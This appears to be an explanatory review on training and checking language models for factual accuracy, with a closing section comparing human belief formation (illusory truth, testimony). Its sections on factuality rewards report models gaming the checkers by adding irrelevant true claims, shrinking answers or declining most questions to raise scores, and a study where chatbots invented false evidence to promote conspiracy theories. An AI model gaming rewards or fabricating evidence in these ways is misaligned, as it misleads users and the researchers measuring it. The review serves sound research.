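With this method, Llama-2-7B's accuracy at judging claims about people, places and things rose from 71.7% to 83.5% without human labels. Skipping the consistency step gave 77.5%. Training on the starting statements alone gave 80.0%, and the margins of error overlap, so reasoning about consequences may account for only part of the gain.

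The method can also strengthen a false belief. If the probabilities in the example were 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, accepting the British origin would score 0.729 and rejecting it at most 0.081. Training would then reinforce the error and its consequences. Akyürek and colleagues prove that a simplified version of their method improves accuracy, but the proof assumes that the model's starting answers are likely enough to be right. Documents that implant a falsehood along with its consequences undermine that assumption.

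The model also has to recognize contradictions, which often involve negation. Seo, Moon and Lim (2025), in *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models*, used negation to reword existing hallucination-detection tests. Models had difficulty detecting the hallucinations and often made inconsistent judgments. Similarly, other models registered the word "not" without changing their answers.

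Later work combines consistency checks with facts from outside the model. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025), a survey, describes a method by Ghosh and colleagues that uses facts from a knowledge graph to test how models handle claims joined by "and", "or" and "if". They then fine-tune the models on facts from the graph. This can correct false beliefs even when they are consistent with one another, but only on subjects that the graph covers.

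### Looking up each claim

A paragraph can contain dozens of claims, some true and some false, so one verdict on the whole paragraph gives little information. Programs such as FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore divide the work. Details differ, but the usual steps are:

1. A language model splits the answer into separate claims. "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw and won two Nobel Prizes" becomes two.
2. It makes each claim understandable alone, for example by replacing "she" with a name.
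3. A search program looks for evidence about each claim.
4. A language model judges whether the evidence supports the claim.

If the evidence supports S of the T claims, the answer's precision is S/T. Precision ignores what an answer leaves out, so some researchers also compare S with an expected number of claims, K. They define recall as S/K, capped at 1, and combine it with precision into an F1 score. With K set at 20:

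| Answer | Supported claims | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 claims | 5 | 100% | 25% | 40% |
| 40 claims | 32 | 80% | 100% | 89% |

Checks that use web search cover more subjects than the medical database Alber and colleagues used, but they depend on the pages the search finds. They also use a language model in at least two steps, which can introduce new errors.

Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, found that these checking programs also give credit for true claims that are irrelevant to the question. Removing such claims lowered precision by 4 to 15 percentage points for models that gave long answers. Changing the source of evidence, the judging model or the expected number of claims affected the scores more than any of the training methods tested. A small difference between two models' scores may therefore come from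 how the scores were measured.

### Running code and checking proofs

Some answers can be checked with much less judgment. A computer can run a program and compare its output with the expected result, or check whether each step of a formal proof follows from the rules. If the checking software works correctly, it will reject an invalid step no matter how convincing the step sounds.

Running a program shows only what it does on the inputs tested. Suppose a model writes a program that treats every year divisible by four as a leap year. It gives the right answers for 2000, 2023 and 2024, but it is wrong about 1900, which wasn't a leap year because most century years are exceptions.

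A formal proof can cover every possible year for a program that identifies leap years. Someone first writes a specification, a precise statement of what the program should do, and a proof assistant such as Lean then checks a proof that the program always does this. If the specification omits the exception for century years, the program can be wrong even with a valid proof.

The same problem occurs in mathematics. In Lean's standard library, dividing a number by zero gives zero, a convention that keeps the definition simple, so Lean accepts a proof that 1/0 = 0. The proof is correct under that definition, but the statement doesn't mean what most readers would expect. A person still has to check that the formal statement matches the question.

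Most factual claims have no formal statement that a proof could check. A proof can show that a city's population doubled if it went from one million to two million, but it can't show that either figure is right, because the figures have to come from a count.

Exact checks have become important in training models to reason because they provide reliable, easily computed rewards for mathematics and code. The benefit doesn't automatically extend to other facts. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) compared two reasoning models with similar models that don't reason at length first. The reasoning models had lower average precision on six sets of questions that call for long answers. DeepSeek-R1 scored 44.7%, compared with 55.0% for DeepSeek-V3, and QwQ-32B scored 38.3%, compared with 51.4% for Qwen2.5-32B. The researchers suspect that training focused on mathematics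 and code neglected factual accuracy, but they didn't test this explanation separately, and all four models are now old.

### Rewarding answers that pass the check

Developers can use a fact-checking program during training and reward the model for answers that pass. The program compares answers with evidence, which the next-token loss does not do. But the reward can also train the model to exploit whatever the program fails to measure.

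Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a faster version of VeriScore. Their general formula for the reward was

S/(T + 1) + λ ln(1 + S) + μR

The first part is roughly the precision. The second rewards answers with more supported claims, and the third adds a bonus (R = 1) if a language model prefers the answer to one from the original model. The weights λ and μ set how much the second and third parts count. The table shows the results with different parts switched on.

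| Reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to the original model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and number of claims | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and preference | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

The third row has the best factual scores and the least useful answers. The model had learned to add general statements that were true but had little to do with the question. When asked who Leon Wildes was in an early experiment, a model answered that he was an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Adding the preference term largely solved this problem while keeping most of the gain in precision.

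Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, instead used an all-or-nothing reward, which was 1 if a checker found no contradiction between the answer and a set of web pages, and 0 otherwise. This reduced the average share of false claims in Qwen3-8B's long answers from 61.9% to 37.5%. Its biographies shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, mostly because the model dropped false claims. The number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6.

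The model also left more short questions unanswered after training, as expected when the reward accepts "I don't know." When the researchers required an answer, its accuracy was about the same as before, so the training hadn't erased what the model had learned earlier.

The reward can miss false claims, because a page can contradict a claim only if it covers the same subject. An invented detail about an obscure person could pass because no page mentions it. The researchers left out training questions for which they found fewer than three pages. This reduces the problem but also gives the model less practice with obscure subjects.

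### Saying less

A model can avoid false claims by making fewer claims. When Chen, Asai and colleagues weakened the penalty that kept the model close to its original behavior, the model earned the reward with very short, uninformative answers. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) describes adding terms for detail and relevance to a factuality reward to prevent overly short answers.

*From Refuse to Richness* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured what such answers leave out. For each question, language models wrote a checklist of points that a good answer should cover. The researchers trained two models using three different rewards. The first was given only if every sentence in an answer had support, the second depended only on the checklist, and the third combined the two with a small bonus for relevance. Coverage is a score from 0 to 1, based mainly on the essential points on the checklist.

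| Model | Reward | Fully supported answers | Coverage | Claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | No extra training | 21.4% | 0.459 | 16.0 |
| | Support only | 41.2% | 0.334 | 11.7 |
| | Checklist only | 9.7% | 0.546 | 36.0 |
| | Combined | 27.3% | 0.499 | 24.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | No extra training | 20.6% | 0.364 | 19.4 |
| | Support only | 51.2% | 0.163 | 8.6 |
| | Checklist only | 14.9% | 0.528 | 34.5 |
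| | Combined | 38.2% | 0.461 | 17.8 |

Rewarding support alone roughly doubled the share of fully supported answers, or more, but a short answer has fewer chances to contain an error. Suppose that each claim is supported with the same probability p, independently of the others. An answer with n claims is then fully supported with probability pⁿ. For the DeepSeek model, 20.6% with 19.4 claims implies that p is about 92%. Keeping p the same and reducing the number of claims to 8.6 gives

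0.92^8.6 ≈ 0.49

This is close to the observed 51.2%, so the model's answers may have become shorter without each claim becoming much more reliable. The same calculation for Qwen gives about 32%, which accounts for roughly half of its improvement. These are rough estimates because real claims aren't independent and answers vary in length.

The combined reward increased support less, but both models covered more of the checklist than before training. Language models also generated the checklists, so an important point they left out would earn no reward.

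### Repeating the experiments

Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce five methods of training for factual accuracy, including the one by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues. They could not fully reproduce any of them. When they applied all five to the same model and tested them in the same way, none made the model significantly better overall, except in two of the comparisons on long answers.

Several models learned to satisfy their rewards in unhelpful ways. One, trained on short questions with stored answers, gave one-word answers even when the prompt asked for a long one. A released version of another model seemed to improve from 2.00 to 5.71 on SimpleQA, but the score left out the questions it declined, which were most of them. The model trained with Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' reward included supported but irrelevant claims in 36% of its biographies.

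These results don't refute every original study. Amatya and colleagues could run only a tenth as much training as Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, and they had to replace parts that other researchers hadn't released. They also didn't test the all-or-nothing reward. But the published improvements depend on details of training and measurement that may not carry over to another model.

### Telling a model to be accurate

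A model may be able to recognize some of its false claims without further training or search. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found evidence for this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans, reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to argue for or against it.

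The first experiment used GPT-4o with its safeguards removed, and the second used the standard model. In the third, the researchers told the standard model to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and another AI system with web access checked the chatbot's claims.

| GPT-4o version | Change in belief when arguing for | Change in belief when arguing against | False claims when arguing for |
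|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |

The instruction greatly weakened the case for conspiracy theories but hardly affected the case against them. In 14.8% of the conversations where the model was supposed to promote a theory, it didn't, and it often argued against the theory as it presented the facts. When it did argue for the theory, it was only 64% as persuasive as the standard model.

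The model didn't achieve this by saying much less. Conversations averaged 12.6 concrete, checkable claims about the theory before the instruction and 12.0 after it. GPT-4o must therefore have had some ability to tell its true claims from its false ones, but hadn't used it when the prompt allowed it to lie. This fits the evidence that a network can represent whether a statement is true without using that information in its answer.

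The same instruction might not stop ordinary hallucinations. The model had been inventing evidence because its task was to persuade, and the instruction changed that task. A model that states a falsehood it learned in training lacks the knowledge to correct it. When Slocum and colleagues told their models to answer from common sense and first principles, most of the implanted beliefs survived.

Newer models differed widely in the fourth experiment, in which the researchers allowed all the models to invent evidence. When told to promote a theory, GPT-5.2 usually argued against it, and only 3.6% of its claims were false. The share was 40.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, 82.1% for Grok 4 and 88.6% for Gemini 3 Pro. These figures measure what the models did when allowed to lie, not how often they are wrong in normal use.

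GPT-4o increased belief in conspiracy theories by 4.6 points even when instructed to be accurate. It could select suggestive facts, leave out their context, or place true statements side by side so that they implied something false. Checking each claim separately would miss this, because every claim could be true even if the conclusion was false.

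## Do people check what they learn any better?

People in Costello and colleagues' experiments became more convinced of a conspiracy theory after GPT-4o argued for it, although about a quarter of its claims were false. Results like this support a common reply to complaints about neural networks, that people also absorb what they hear. Psychologists and philosophers debated how far that is true long before chatbots existed.

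### Belief before doubt

The philosopher René Descartes thought that people first understand a statement and then decide whether to accept it. Baruch Spinoza thought that people accept a statement as they understand it and can reject it only afterwards.

*Unbelieving the Unbelievable* (Gilbert, Krull and Malone, 1990) compares the two views to libraries. In Descartes' library, the librarian puts a red tag on fiction and a blue one on nonfiction, so an untagged book is one that nobody has checked. In Spinoza's library, only fiction gets a tag, so an unchecked novel looks like nonfiction. The two systems give the same results unless something interrupts the tagging.

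The researchers therefore interrupted people. They told 35 students they would learn Hopi words, though the words were nonsense. Each student read statements such as "A twyrin is a doctor", and the word "true" or "false" followed most of them. Sometimes a tone sounded just after that word, and the student had to press a button quickly. Later, the students had to say which statements had been true.

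| | Not interrupted | Interrupted |
|---|---|---|
| True statements identified correctly | 55% | 58% |
| False statements identified correctly | 55% | 35% |
| True statements mistaken for false | 22% | 17% |
| False statements mistaken for true | 21% | 33% |

Interrupting the students made them worse only at remembering that a statement was false, as Spinoza's view predicts. But each student saw only two interrupted statements of each kind, and the increase in how often they mistook false statements for true ones was not quite statistically significant.

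A second experiment tested whether a warning would help. Women watched videos of smiling men and learned, either before or after each face, whether the man's happiness was real. Interruption cut their accuracy on the false smiles from 65% to 35%, and knowing in advance made no detectable difference. But the experiment could easily have missed a benefit, because it had only 18 women, and each was interrupted on just one false smile she had been warned about and one she learned about afterward.

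In a third experiment, people learned facts about an imaginary animal called a glark. Speed-reading a false statement about the animal made them less likely to recognize the statement as false about ten seconds later (75.5% correct instead of 83.1%). Judging the statement carefully the first time did not have this effect.

In *You can't not believe everything you read* (1993), Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone tested whether such errors affect decisions. According to Marsh and Yang (2017), participants played the judge in robbery cases and read crime reports that marked which statements were true and which were false. Some also had to search for the digit 5 in a moving string of numbers. The participants doing this search recommended sentences averaging 11.15 years when the false statements made the crime sound worse and 5.83 years when they excused it. For the other participants, the averages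 were 7.03 and 6.03 years. These averages come from Read the Sequences, a site that collects essays by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky.

### Claims that people reject at once

Nobody has any prior reason to doubt that a twyrin is a doctor, and later researchers found that the bias depends a great deal on whether people have such a reason. In 2009, Richter, Schroeder and Woehrmann found the bias for claims about which people knew little, such as "toothpaste contains sulfur", but not for claims they could easily judge, such as "soft soap is edible". In *Plausibility matters* (2022), Vorms, Harris and colleagues registered their plan in advance and repeated the Hopi experiment with both plausible and implausible statements. The bias towards "true" did not hold for the implausible statements, which people seemed to treat as false from the start.

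The bias also depends on what a statement would mean if it were false. Hasson (2005) found the bias for descriptions such as "this person walks barefoot to work", which tell us little about the person if they are false. It did not appear for "this person is liberal", perhaps because people can store the denial as "this person is conservative" instead of tagging the statement as false.

Some of the original effect may have come from guessing. Street and Kingstone (2016) found that distraction led people to answer "true" more often when they had to choose between "true" and "false", but not when they could also answer "unsure". Gilbert and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. Their first experiment included a "no information" button, and students who misjudged statements they had never seen called them false more often than true. But later experiments that estimated memory separately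 from guessing contradicted the Spinozan account. With nonsense words like the original ones, distraction weakened memory for the feedback "true" but not for "false".

Some philosophers still defend the Spinozan view. *Belief* argues that people go on to use information they accepted while distracted as a premise in their reasoning, as with the prison sentences. But the evidence as a whole supports the narrower claim that people tend to accept a statement when they have little to check it against.

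Similarly, the models that Slocum and colleagues trained on false documents absorbed plausible falsehoods more easily than absurd ones. But Vorms and colleagues' participants seemed to reject absurd claims immediately, whereas next-token training changes a model's weights most strongly on text to which the model assigned a low probability.

### Repetition

People are more likely to believe a statement they have seen before. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. In a typical experiment, people rate how interesting some statements are, then judge whether each statement in a mix of those and new ones is true. The usual explanation is that familiar statements are easier to process, and people take this ease, called fluency, as a sign of truth.

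In *The trajectory of truth*, Henderson, Simons and Barr asked people to rate how true statements were, immediately and after a day, a week and a month. People rated repeated statements as truer than new ones each time, averaging 4.52 against 4.14 overall, but the effect shrank as the delay grew.

Lisa Fazio and colleagues found in *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (2015) that repetition raised people's belief even in statements that contradicted what they knew, such as "The Atlantic Ocean is the largest ocean on Earth". Researchers had long assumed that repetition raises belief only when people don't know the answer.

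They explained this with a model in which fluency comes first and people search their memory only if fluency has not already settled the matter. Let F be the chance that fluency settles it, K the chance of recalling the right answer, and G the chance of guessing "true". The probability that someone calls a false statement true is then

F + (1 − F)(1 − K)G

If people search their memory first, it is instead

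(1 − K)[F + (1 − F)G]

Suppose G is 0.5 and repetition raises F from 0.2 to 0.3. The table shows how often people would call the false statement true.

| | New, answer unknown (K = 0) | Repeated, answer unknown | New, answer well known (K = 0.9) | Repeated, answer well known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency first | 60% | 65% | 24% | 33.5% |
| Memory first | 60% | 65% | 6% | 6.5% |

The two models differ most on falsehoods that people know well, so these provide the best test. *Rethinking Knowledge’s Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) first reanalyzed seven existing datasets. A modified memory-first model explained them about as well as the fluency-first model. In a new experiment with 198 people, repetition had less effect on very implausible falsehoods than on plausible ones, and the memory-first model fitted the results much better.

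In a second new experiment, people saw a hint before each statement. For example, "Helicopters require fuel while gliders do not" came before the claim that a helicopter is an airplane without an engine. The hints made people more accurate but did not reduce the effect of repetition. The memory-first model fitted better again, though not well. Knowledge therefore seems to protect people more than Fazio and colleagues concluded, but not completely.

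*Only Half of What I'll Tell You Is True* (Jalbert, Newman and Schwarz, 2020) found that warning people, before they saw any statements, that some would be false weakened the illusory truth effect but did not eliminate it. Asking people to judge accuracy at the first reading can also help, but only if they already have the relevant knowledge, according to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society. Judging accuracy did not protect people against obscure falsehoods such as "The twenty-first U.S. president was Garfield".

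Warnings in a model's training documents had a similar weakness, since they protected it only from claims that its earlier training already contradicted.

### Epistemic vigilance

Dan Sperber and colleagues argued in *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010) that people must have evolved ways to filter what others tell them. Otherwise, they reasoned, liars could exploit people so easily that listening would stop being worthwhile. Listeners consider whether a speaker is competent or has a motive to deceive them, and whether the claim fits what they already believe.

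On this view, the students in Gilbert and colleagues' experiments had no reason to be vigilant, because they had no beliefs about twyrins, no reason to distrust the experimenter, and nothing to lose by being wrong. Mercier (2017) disagrees with researchers and textbook writers who have used such experiments, along with studies of conformity and obedience, to support claims that people are gullible. In his book *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), he argues that propaganda and advertising usually persuade few people who were not already inclined to agree.

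Baker and Wagner note in *Evaluating information for truthfulness* (1987) that many people do not routinely compare new information with what they already know. People who do may reject a true claim because it conflicts with a false belief.

A network can learn something like the first and third of Sperber's checks, since it can learn which sources agree with the rest of its data and can resist claims that contradict earlier training. Checking a source's motives is harder. A model may learn from books and news reports that companies exaggerate in advertisements, and may use this when someone asks about a particular advertisement. But when it trains on the advertisement itself, predicting the exaggeration lowers its loss.

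### Hume, Reid and Coady

Philosophers call what people learn from others testimony, and they disagree about what justifies believing it. David Hume argued in 1748 that the only reason to trust witnesses is that experience has shown that reports tend to match the facts. This view is called reductionism because it reduces trust in testimony to other grounds, such as perception and memory.

Thomas Reid, writing in 1764, thought that people naturally tend to tell the truth and to believe what others tell them. He believed children start out trusting everyone and learn caution from being deceived. In *Testimony* (1992), C. A. J. Coady defends a similar position by arguing that nobody could meet Hume's standard. People know even their own date of birth only because someone told them. They have personally checked very few of the reports they rely on, often by comparing them with other reports.

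These arguments are about when belief is justified, while Gilbert and colleagues studied how it forms. Whether someone accepts a claim automatically or hesitates doesn't show whether they are entitled to accept it. But the question of justification still helps to describe what a network lacks.

Training resembles Reid's default in that it changes the network's weights without first checking whether a text is reliable. But Reid's child believes the speaker, whereas a network learns what people are likely to write. If two sources contradict each other, the network can learn to predict both without accepting either as true.

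Hume's approach requires some facts that don't come from testimony, and a network trained only on text has none. The model that Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained learned which source was more reliable, but only by comparing the sources' claims with other text. Coady would say that people are often in nearly the same position. But they do have some independent checks. A visitor to Berlin can touch what remains of the Wall, while a model trained on documents that call the Wall a fiction can only compare them with other documents. If a computer runs the code a model is trained on, the model gets a few results that don't depend on anyone's report, but only about programs.

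So a text-trained network is most like a listener who has heard an enormous number of reports and observed nothing. Coady's argument makes this seem less strange, but people still differ from the network, because even a few direct observations can expose an error that every report repeats.

### Sources, evidence, stakes and corrections

Comparisons between people and models are often unfair because they give one side more help. A fair comparison matches a person who can use a library with a model that can search, or a person answering from memory with a model answering from its weights.

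People and models both retain little about where a claim came from. According to The Debrief's *Repetition Creates False Memories*, people often remember a claim but forget where they heard it, and repetition can make them think they knew it all along. Still, a person can sometimes remember that a claim came from an unreliable friend. A model may associate a claim with a type of source, but its weights contain no list of the documents it was trained on. A model that has just searched the web can identify its sources better than a person or a model relying on training alone, because the pages are still in its context.

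People can also look for evidence while they are learning. A student who doubts a textbook can open another, whereas a network in pretraining processes whatever text comes next and cannot search for other text. People don't use this advantage as much as they could. For example, few regularly click through from a chatbot to its sources.

People and networks differ more in what happens when they are wrong. Someone who believes that cakes bake at 450°F will soon burn one. In pretraining, an error about a drug dose and an error about a film director add the same amount to the loss if the model gave the correct words the same probability. But many of people's beliefs also have little effect on their own lives, and Mercier argues that this is why people can believe wild political rumors while remaining careful about everyday matters.

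People often keep relying on information after it has been corrected. In an experiment by Johnson and Seifert (1994), participants read that a warehouse fire had started near a closet containing paint and gas cylinders, and later that the closet had been empty. Many still used the paint and gas to explain details of the fire. They did so less when the correction also gave another cause, such as arson. Lewandowsky (2012) gives the real example of Listerine, whose maker had to run advertisements withdrawing its claim that the mouthwash prevented colds. The advertisements had limited effect despite the company's fairly large budget.

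The models that Tian and Rizoiu corrected had a similar problem, because they ranked the true capital higher when asked directly but could not use it properly. The causes may be quite different, since Johnson and Seifert's participants needed something to fill the gap in a story, while the models' answers to related questions had become almost random. When a user corrects a chatbot, the correction is also usually lost when the conversation ends, unless the system saves it.

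### People and models on the same test

In *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models*, Griffin and colleagues (2023) ran an illusory truth experiment online with 1,000 people and prompted a language model to simulate another 1,000. Both groups rated statements as more truthful if they had already rated them on something else, such as how interesting they were. Neither group showed the same effect when the second rating was of interest, sentiment or importance. The model saw the repeated statements in its context, so the experiment did not test the effect of repetition in training data. The model may also have learned from psychology papers how people behave in such experiments.

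In the original TruthfulQA study, which tested common misconceptions, people answered 94% of the questions truthfully, while the best model answered 58% truthfully. That model was GPT-3, released in 2020, and it was at a disadvantage because the researchers had chosen many of the questions after GPT-3 got them wrong. A comparable test for people would use questions that a particular group of people had already answered wrongly.
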